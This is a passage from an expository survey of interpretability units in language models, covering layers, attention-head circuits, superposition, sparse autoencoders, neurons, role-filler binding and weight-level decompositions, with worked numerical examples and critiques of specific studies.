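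Broad stages don't tell us whether later layers build on earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. They ran each problem normally and then again with one layer skipped, and calculated how much each later layer's contribution changed:

‖c′ₖ − cₖ‖ / ‖cₖ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The ratio is 0 if layer *k* adds exactly what it did before, and 1 if the change is as large as the original contribution.

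Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers added, often by a lot. Skipping one in the second half barely changed what later layers added, yet it affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping an early one. In the equation for deletion, an early layer matters largely through the later layers that use its output, while a late layer matters mainly through its own correction. Csordás and colleagues measured the largest change across all positions and prompts, not the average, so they wouldn't miss a late layer that was only occasionally useful. That makes the weak effects in the second half more convincing, though they tested only ten problems, which is a small sample.

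In a second experiment they skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had hardly any effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. They also compared the unfinished stream with the vocabulary after each layer to get a prediction, which the model normally does only at the end. These predictions started to approach the final one at around the same midpoint. It seems that the first half gathers information that the model can reuse, and the second half mostly refines its guess about the next token.

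Csordás and colleagues found no sign that transformers use more layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require more steps. One would expect them to, because a transformer can use an intermediate result only in a later layer than the one that produced it. They also trained simple linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. A researcher who finds something a third of the way up one model should therefore look for it a third of the way up another, rather than in the layer with the same number.

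Later work mostly supports this division. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that larger models have more layers that build on one another, but that these make up about the same proportion of the total. Neither training a model to reason at length nor giving it harder tasks noticeably increased that proportion. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds mixed results for models fine-tuned, or trained further, on puzzles about family relationships, depending on the kind of training. Models that had to keep their general language ability did not reach plausible answers sooner on easier puzzles, but they did start combining information in earlier layers.

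*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of proteins, where skipping late layers usually has little effect on the layers after them. However, the models that don't generate a protein from one end to the other have a second region of weak influence near the start. The division into two halves may therefore depend on what a model learns to predict as well as on the residual stream.

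### Repeating a block of layers

If neighbouring layers carry out one process together, perhaps the right unit is a block of layers. David Noel Ng, an amateur, argues for this in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026). He took a version of Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and had it run layers 45 to 51 a second time before continuing, without changing any weights. The resulting model reached first place on a public leaderboard of open models in 2024.

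The improvement was smaller than the ranking suggests. The average score over six tests rose by 2.61 per cent, from about 43.6 to 44.75 out of 100. Nearly all of the gain came from two tests, one of multi-step reasoning about stories and one of difficult maths. The score on a test of following instructions fell by 2.05 per cent. Ng had chosen the block using other tasks (16 arithmetic questions and a set of questions about people's emotions), so the leaderboard was a fair check on his choice. But he selected it from more than 3,000 possible blocks, and his account is a blog post that no one has formally reviewed.

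His more ambitious claim is that the block is indivisible. When he repeated single middle layers instead, the model almost always got worse, and he concluded that the layers work like steps in a recipe and have to be repeated together. In another model, GLM-4.7, he found what he called a "math organ". Repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended within a narrow range of layers, and the same blocks did not help with emotions.

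Another explanation is that repeating a single layer pushes the stream too far in one direction, while the layers in a block partly correct one another. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a method for repeating layers that blends the results to keep them stable, which suggests that overshooting is a real problem. If that is why repeating single layers fails, repeating a block could work even if the block has no function of its own. To show that the block is an organ for maths, Ng would need a double dissociation between it and another block.

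Ng also suggests that early layers translate any input into a common internal form, and late layers translate it back. He got the idea from a model that could answer questions written in Base64, a code that turns text into apparently random characters. His second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), returns to the theme, and its subtitle mentions "hints of a Universal Language?" Repeating layers can't by itself establish that there is a common form, because a repeated block might improve the answers whatever form its contents take.

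Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which layers to repeat. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) report in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, published in the peer-reviewed *Findings* of the EMNLP conference, that performance often improves considerably when the first attention layers are run one or two extra times. They repeated only attention, not the neurons, so their result doesn't directly contradict Ng's, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that early layers merely translate. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) supports repeating the middle layers, though its clearest gains are in models to which engineers had added layers during training.

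The sharpest conflict is with Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, another preprint by an independent researcher, which places the useful blocks near the start and the end. Ng thought that larger models would benefit more because their functions are better separated. In Panuganti's test of 250 questions, repeating a block helped models with up to 3 billion weights and hurt both of the models with about 7 billion:

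| Model | Weights (billions) | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 49.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 |

The differences are small. The 1.5-billion-weight model answered one more question correctly, and the largest answered four fewer. Mistral, which lost 5.6 points here, had improved from 29.4 to 70.6 per cent on a narrower reasoning test, but those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. Panuganti also claims that moving a block by one layer can remove the benefit, but with tests this short, that could easily be noise. None of these models is near the size of Ng's, so his result could still be right for very large ones. Together, the experiments show that some pretrained models can use their own layers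 twice, but don't yet identify a block that works as a unit across models.

### Brains and useless organs

Names taken from anatomy make weak evidence look stronger. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, labels the layers of SmolLM2-135M, a model with 30 layers and 135 million weights. It bases all the labels on perplexity measured on ten English sentences. It calls layer 11 the "Model brain", assigns "reasoning" to layers 8 to 11, and calls several others "padding". It labels layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers", which supposedly make the model worse.

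What Wietrzykowski calls ablation replaces a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights, so it doesn't delete the layer either. For layer 11, this multiplied perplexity by about 635. But averaging can fail even when two layers compute the same thing, because neuron 5 in one may do the job of neuron 90 in the other. Garcia found that it could fail badly for layers that passed the replacement and swap tests. A second test, adding random noise to the weights, also did far more damage in layer 11 than in any other layer tested, so layer 11 seems unusually fragile. None of the tests required reasoning, so the experiment doesn't connect this fragility with reasoning.

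The evidence for useless layers is weaker still. Layer 29, the last, counts as redundant because the averaging test recorded no change, but it has only one neighbour, so there was probably nothing to average. When Wietrzykowski added noise to it, perplexity rose from 22.6 to 1,289. Setting all nine "redundant" layers to zero at once raised perplexity to more than 15 million. Those nine include the first and last layers, so we can't tell whether the others had been backing one another up, as two kidneys do, or whether losing the first and last was enough to break the model.

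In the anti-layers, averaging raised perplexity by 5.0 per cent in layer 14 and lowered it by 0.6 per cent in layer 17. Noise lowered it in both, to 19.4 and 18.5. This is a curious result, but ten sentences can't show that a layer is harmful in general, so the test is worth repeating on a few thousand sentences of several kinds.

Biologists call an organ vestigial if it has lost most of the function it had in an ancestor. The human appendix was long the standard example, but it turned out to contain immune tissue. A layer has no ancestors, but researchers might still call one vestigial if they test it on only one kind of text, because such a test can easily miss what the layer does. Csordás and colleagues cite experiments in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its performance on a broad multiple-choice exam but clearly damaged its maths.

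### Where layers are the right unit

Removing a layer is a natural way to make a model faster, because the computer then skips all of that layer's arithmetic. When Garcia removed 5 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and rebuilt the program, the model's delay fell by 12.6 per cent, close to the 13.9 per cent expected from the number of layers. Even the best choice of five layers raised perplexity by about 45 per cent, but brief retraining recovered roughly half of the damage from pruning. It is harder to speed up a model by removing a few neurons from every layer, because the computer still has to run the same number of steps.

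Layers also help in deciding where to read information out of a model. Csordás and colleagues mention research in which activations from the middle of a model often worked better than those from the end for tasks other than predicting text. This makes sense if the last layers mainly serve to predict the next token. Information about words may be best read from much earlier layers. Busigin and Pinter trained a simple classifier to judge from early activations alone whether a model had put a word together from its fragments. Given one success and one failure, the classifier would rank them correctly about 94 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the amount of context.

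Searching a model layer by layer takes little compute because there are so few layers. For example, someone who wants to detect whether a message is a complaint can train one classifier on each of a model's 32 layers, test them all on new messages and keep the best.

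## Describing a network by attention heads, neurons and learned features

To explain how information about complaints got into layer 16, researchers have to look at the parts inside the layers. GPT-2 small has far fewer attention heads than neurons, so heads are easier to start with. Heads also carry information between positions, which makes them a natural unit for explaining how a model connects words that are far apart.

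### A circuit of attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. They made 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average of 3.56 points. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent on this task. Wang and colleagues compared just the two names, which may explain the difference, since it is harder for the right name to beat every other token as well.)

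A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and choosing the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a set of units and the connections among them that together produce one behaviour.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, while path patching isolates a single connection by changing the output for only one chosen part. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with its names replaced by three unrelated ones. If the model's preference for "Mary" then falls, the connection normally carries information the task requires.

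Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output directly. Three of them, the name movers, direct most of their attention from the last word to "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it gave all its attention to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then asked which heads determine where the name movers attend, and after that which heads those depend on:

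| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 in all | Detect that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

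Induction heads were already known to continue repeated patterns. After "Harry Potter" has occurred once, for example, they raise the score of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". A head's best-known function is therefore not always its function in a particular circuit.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with an average, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name. But these heads are only part of the explanation, because the experiment left all the neurons in place and the model depends on them. Removing the neurons from one layer made little difference, except in the first layer, whereas removing them from all the later layers at once destroyed the model's ability to pick the right name.

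Unexpectedly, removing all three name movers at once lowered the preference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over their function. This suggested that the circuit might be missing other parts. If it were complete, removing some of its heads from the circuit alone should have about the same effect as removing them from the whole model. The effects were similar when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst combinations found some where the two results differed by as much as 3.09 points, almost the size of the original preference. Those combinations mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

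Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the circuit relies on finding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should lead the model to the wrong answer. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This is good evidence for the general account, though they admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

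These results all concern one kind of sentence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite later work in which a circuit that explained a behaviour on the original test inputs failed on different ones. They argue that ablating a circuit can show that it matters for the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour has no other source. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer didn't attend to either name, so the same account may not hold even for the next model in the family.

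A head can also carry more than one signal. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and, separately, where that name first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect. We can't tell the two signals apart if the head is our smallest unit.

### How three features can share two neurons

Neurons are about a hundred times smaller than heads, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, such as leaves and dice. One explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction that overlaps with the others. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this arrangement in small networks in 2022 and called it superposition.

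Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features: whether a text is about law, cooking or chess. Three directions can't all be at right angles on a plane, but they can be evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart:

law = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is positive for law and negative for both cooking and chess. The second is positive for cooking and negative for chess. Neither has a single meaning, although each feature does. A later part of the network can read a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction and treating negative results as zero:

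| Text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Law reading | Cooking reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the readings are exactly right. With two, each present feature reads at half strength, and with three they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Interference between any two features can be much smaller in a real model, which might have 768 dimensions instead of two. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.04, compared with 0.5 in our example.

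Superposition also makes neuron ablations hard to interpret. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the law feature and lowers the readings for cooking and chess from 1 to 0.75. Someone who tested the neuron only on legal texts might call it the law neuron and miss the other two effects.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and only a few are present at once, it may be possible to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, called a dictionary.

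Let *x* be the vector of activations, such as the contents of the residual stream at one position. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each of the *m* features is:

fᵢ = g(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the autoencoder reads feature *i*, bᵢ is a constant, and *g* makes small and negative values zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the results to build an approximation to *x*:

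x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second is a penalty for using many features, which in the original design is λ times the sum of the activations. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could rebuild *x* almost perfectly without finding meaningful features. After training, researchers or a language model read the texts on which each feature is most active and write a description of the feature.

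The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are present. If a feature has strength 1 and the autoencoder records it as f, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the recorded strength is 0.9 instead of 1. A newer design, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations, but it then uses *k* features for every token, however simple or complicated the text.

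Either way, something is lost. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. Doubling the smallest dictionary reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 2.22. They also replaced the real stream with each autoencoder's approximation and measured the model's predictions on a scale where 0 is the result of setting the stream to zero and 100 is the normal model. The smallest dictionary scored 91.5 and the one twice its size scored 94.2. Even the missing 6 per cent may be a serious loss, because the scale starts from a model with an empty stream in its eighth layer, which can hardly predict anything.

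### How long the list of features should be

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, much as an anatomist chooses between organs and tissues. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a feature that was active on Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for stretches of Base64 that encode ordinary text. The researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features.

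Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their features are indivisible. To test completeness, they added features from a large dictionary to a smaller one. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is dᵢ · dⱼ for directions of length 1. It is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so they carried information it had lacked. Features with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one existing feature usually increased the error, because the same information was then included twice.

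Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore leave some things out, as well as describing others more coarsely.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, because combining features lowers the penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. If the blue and square features are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty for using both is 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" feature gives the same approximation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour the combined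 feature even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary, treating the directions as if they were activations. The new autoencoder expressed each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

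This shows that many features in large dictionaries can be divided into parts, but the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the features' directions. We also do not know whether the model uses the "Einstein" feature as a whole or in parts. One test would be to change only the German part and check whether the model still completes sentences about relativity correctly. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. One general feature is better than three for detecting Base64, but understanding how a model decodes it may require all three.

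### Whether another run finds the same features

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting values. They matched the features in each pair to maximize average similarity, and counted two as shared if both their reading and writing directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30 per cent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

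The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine, about 35 per cent of the features in each were still missing from the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest match in another run was active on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of their features in common, though we would expect a larger share if they were approaching one true list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

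In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to recur across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They found that 52 per cent of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in almost none. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who studied other models and also required the reading directions to match.

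The features that recur contribute most to the approximation and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some of these stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the fact that unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

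Different designs give different results, and there is usually a price for stability:

| Design | Average active features | Variation explained (%) | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

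More training did not solve the problem. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable.

In this study, Gerasimov and colleagues claim that unstable features fall within a stable subspace. Similarly, one surveyor might measure distances north and east while another measures them north-east and north-west, but both describe the same flat surface. To show that this can happen with features, they created synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

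In GPT-2 the evidence is weaker. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would contain, on average, about 62 per cent of the squared length of any direction, so we should expect considerable overlap between runs by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well on the directions from another, which is stronger evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

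They also ran the method on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, yet descriptions of the features could still score highly on the usual test of whether a reader can use the description to predict when a feature will be active. A sensible description is therefore not enough to show that a feature is real. Checking whether the feature recurs is a better test, and it requires only a second training run.

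### The case for returning to neurons

Autoencoders became popular partly because earlier experiments seemed to show that an explanation in terms of neurons would need far too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that those experiments used the entries of the vector that a layer's neurons add to the stream, a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ, as their "neurons". Each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. They think the activations a₁, a₂ and so on are a better choice, because the network applies the function *g* to each of them separately.

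One comparison of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B used sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the output vector, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features.

The rest of the gap came from how researchers estimate each unit's importance. The usual method averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead calculated it once, in a copy of the model with the nonlinear steps frozen at their values for the current input. They used this copy only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuit on the real model. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and about 200, counting each one separately at every position in the sentence, were enough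 to reproduce nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of that preference.

They also examined questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a certain city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Other researchers had already found similar steps using learned features.

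Neurons have some advantages over learned features. They are part of the network, so there is no approximation error and no dictionary size to choose, and two researchers always start with the same list. Finding them also takes no training, whereas an autoencoder may need retraining every time the model changes. Learned features have a further weakness called absorption. A feature for words that begin with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a more specific feature for lions responds instead.

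However, people may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small. In the example with two neurons, a circuit for recognising law needs only the first neuron, but that neuron also responds to cooking and chess. Similarly, the experiment on verbs shows that few neurons matter for choosing between two forms of a verb, but those neurons may also do other things. This choice is also a simple task, and Han and colleagues found an unusually distinct group of neurons for it.

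Those who defend learned features argue that a circuit of neurons explains what happened on the sentences that someone traced, but may not apply to other inputs. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had already made this argument in 2024, in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, there could be other sentences where the first is active and the second is not, so we can't yet say that one generally causes the other. They therefore trained a transcoder, a wide network in which few units are active at once, to give the same outputs as a layer's neurons. The weights between its units are the same for every input, so they can be used to state general rules. Transluce's objection about errors applies to transcoders too, because a transcoder is still an approximation.

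Defenders of learned features can also answer the objection that the features are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It approximated the activations about as well as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training several autoencoders to get one good dictionary.

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but the sparser models are less capable. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the main experiments and argues that the procedure for extracting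 these circuits can misrepresent what the model does. Training a sparse model also doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

### Roles and fillers

Describing a network by its individual neurons or features doesn't show how it binds each word to its place in a sentence, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of a vector for each word, it would be the same as the vector for "dogs chase cats".

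McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think that networks solve it by combining two kinds of vector. A filler vector stands for an element, such as "cats", and a role vector stands for a position, such as the subject. To combine them, one multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a grid of numbers called their tensor product. The grids for all the pairs are then added together. If fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ is its role, the whole representation is

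W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, and *W* and *b* turn the grid into a vector of the right size.

Ignore the verb, and let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Writing each grid with one row per entry of the filler, we get

"cats chase dogs": (2, 2 / 1, 1) + (1, −1 / 3, −3) = (3, 1 / 4, −2)

"dogs chase cats": (1, 1 / 3, 3) + (2, −2 / 1, −1) = (3, −1 / 4, 2)

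The two sentences now have different representations. We can find the subject of the first by multiplying each row by the subject vector, adding up the products and dividing by 2. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for cats. The same calculation with the object vector gives the vector for dogs. But every number in the grid depends on both animals, so we would learn little from studying the numbers separately.

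McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the equation to a network's vectors and then replacing those vectors with the ones the equation produced. The network's behaviour barely changed. This worked in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models, one of which they tested on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" had the role of describing the object instead of the subject. The model then behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one.

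McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that a model has a separate direction for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", because it would need too many. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, it would need 200,000 directions, compared with 10,020 vectors for words and roles. They also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A list of unrelated directions couldn't have predicted this.

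This is the closest anyone has come to replacing part of a network's representations the way a dialysis machine replaces a kidney. But someone has to propose the roles before fitting the equation, while an autoencoder can be trained without such a list. The best argument for learned features over this account is therefore that they may reveal something nobody thought to look for. The two may also be compatible. An autoencoder trained on these representations could learn a feature for "cats as subject", just as one learned "blue square". That feature would be accurate, and would leave out only its relation to the other features that involve cats or subjects.

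### Choosing among these units

Attention heads are best for explaining how information gets from one word to another. Neurons are a good choice for a behaviour that we can already describe and test with pairs of inputs, especially if we want to follow the same model through training. Learned features are more useful when we don't know what to look for, such as when we search thousands of documents for anything a model responds to unexpectedly. If the features change from run to run, it is safer to describe the subspace they lie in. Roles and fillers suit questions where order matters, such as why a model confuses who helped whom.

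A unit is probably too coarse if changing it has unrelated effects. The first neuron in our example fails this test, since removing it affects how the model handles law, cooking and chess. Someone who wants to change how a model handles law should therefore also test the model on topics where its behavior ought to stay the same. However, changing a shared workspace would also have unrelated effects, so they don't always mean that the unit is the wrong one.

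A unit is probably too fine if it never acts without certain others. Suppose that whenever feature 1 is active, feature 2 is active at half the strength of feature 1. Their combined contribution is f₁d₁ + ½f₁d₂, which equals f₁(d₁ + ½d₂), so one feature in the direction d₁ + ½d₂ could replace both. Removing units can also suggest that they are too fine, if removing any one has little effect but removing the whole group has a large effect. This happens with the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, where the useful unit is the group of name movers and their backups. Two features that are always active together in news articles may be active separately in computer code, so it helps to check both kinds of text before merging the features.

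## Describing a network by its weights

GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, together with the short program that uses them, determine its output for any text. No other description of the model is as accurate. But reading the weights at one per second would take almost four years, and even someone who finished would not learn why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

Many different lists of weights describe the same model. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so an engineer can renumber all 3,072 of them, move their weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. The number of ways to do this in one layer has more than 9,000 digits. Changes to different weights can also cancel out. An attention head applies one matrix to the information it collects and another to write the result to the stream, so doubling the first and halving the second leaves the head's output the same.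 We therefore learn little from a single weight of 0.3 unless we know the weights around it.

Most weights also take part in several computations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they object that its parts are polysemantic and that it is too long. A list of individual weights is even longer.

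### Single weights that can ruin a model

In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting one weight to zero could stop a model with billions of weights from producing sensible text. Perplexity rose by about three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. They called such a weight a super weight. The super weight was in an early layer and produced one huge activation, which stayed in the residual stream through the later layers.

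*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models. Removing weights chosen only for their size made no difference, so super weights have to be found by looking for the unusual activation. The paper also notes that the original study covered few families of models, and that the effect may not occur in all of them.

Cyanide kills by blocking a single enzyme that cells need to use oxygen. This shows that the body depends on the enzyme, but not how the body digests food or fights infection. Removing a super weight likewise damages all of a network's abilities at once, so it can't explain any particular one. A super weight is still the right unit for an engineer who wants to compress a model.

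### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps all the weights but looks for larger parts among them. It writes each weight as a sum of contributions from different components, rather than sorting the weights into groups. For example, a weight of 0.3 might be 0.5 from one component and −0.2 from another.

The two neurons that represented law, cooking and chess show why the choice of components matters. These are the weights that connect each topic to each neuron:

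| | Law | Cooking | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We could make each row a component, giving one per neuron. A text about law would then need only the first component, but a text about cooking or chess would need both. We could instead make each column a component, giving one per topic. Every text about a single topic would then need only one. Either set adds up to the original weights, but the columns let us ignore more of the network at a time.

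Braun and colleagues search for such components automatically, using a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Let θ be the network's weights and P₁ to P_C the components, each of which is as large as the whole network. Training minimises three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the average of (θ − P₁ − … − P_C)² over all the weights. Here "faithfulness" means only that the components add up to the original, not that an intervention has confirmed an explanation.
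- **Minimality:** D(f_θ(x), f_κ(x)), the difference between the network's output on input *x* and the output of a reduced network. To build the reduced network, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and adds up only the *k* components with the largest effects. Their sum is κ.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of sᵖ over the components in use, where *p* is between 0 and 1. The numbers *s*, called singular values, measure how strongly a component acts along each of the separate directions it uses in each layer.

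The simplicity loss is lower for components that use few directions and few layers. With *p* = ½, a component with a strength of 1 in each of two directions has a loss of 2, while one with the same total size in a single direction has a strength of 1.41 and a loss of only 1.19.

Each loss rules out a useless decomposition. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could be one component. Without the minimality loss, every weight could be its own component. Without the faithfulness loss, the components could produce the right outputs by a method the network doesn't use.

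### Recovering known parts

Researchers first tested parameter decomposition on toy networks small enough that they could work out the true parts. One of these networks compressed 40 inputs into 10 numbers and was trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers, so it should have one part for each input. Braun and colleagues found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6 per cent too small.

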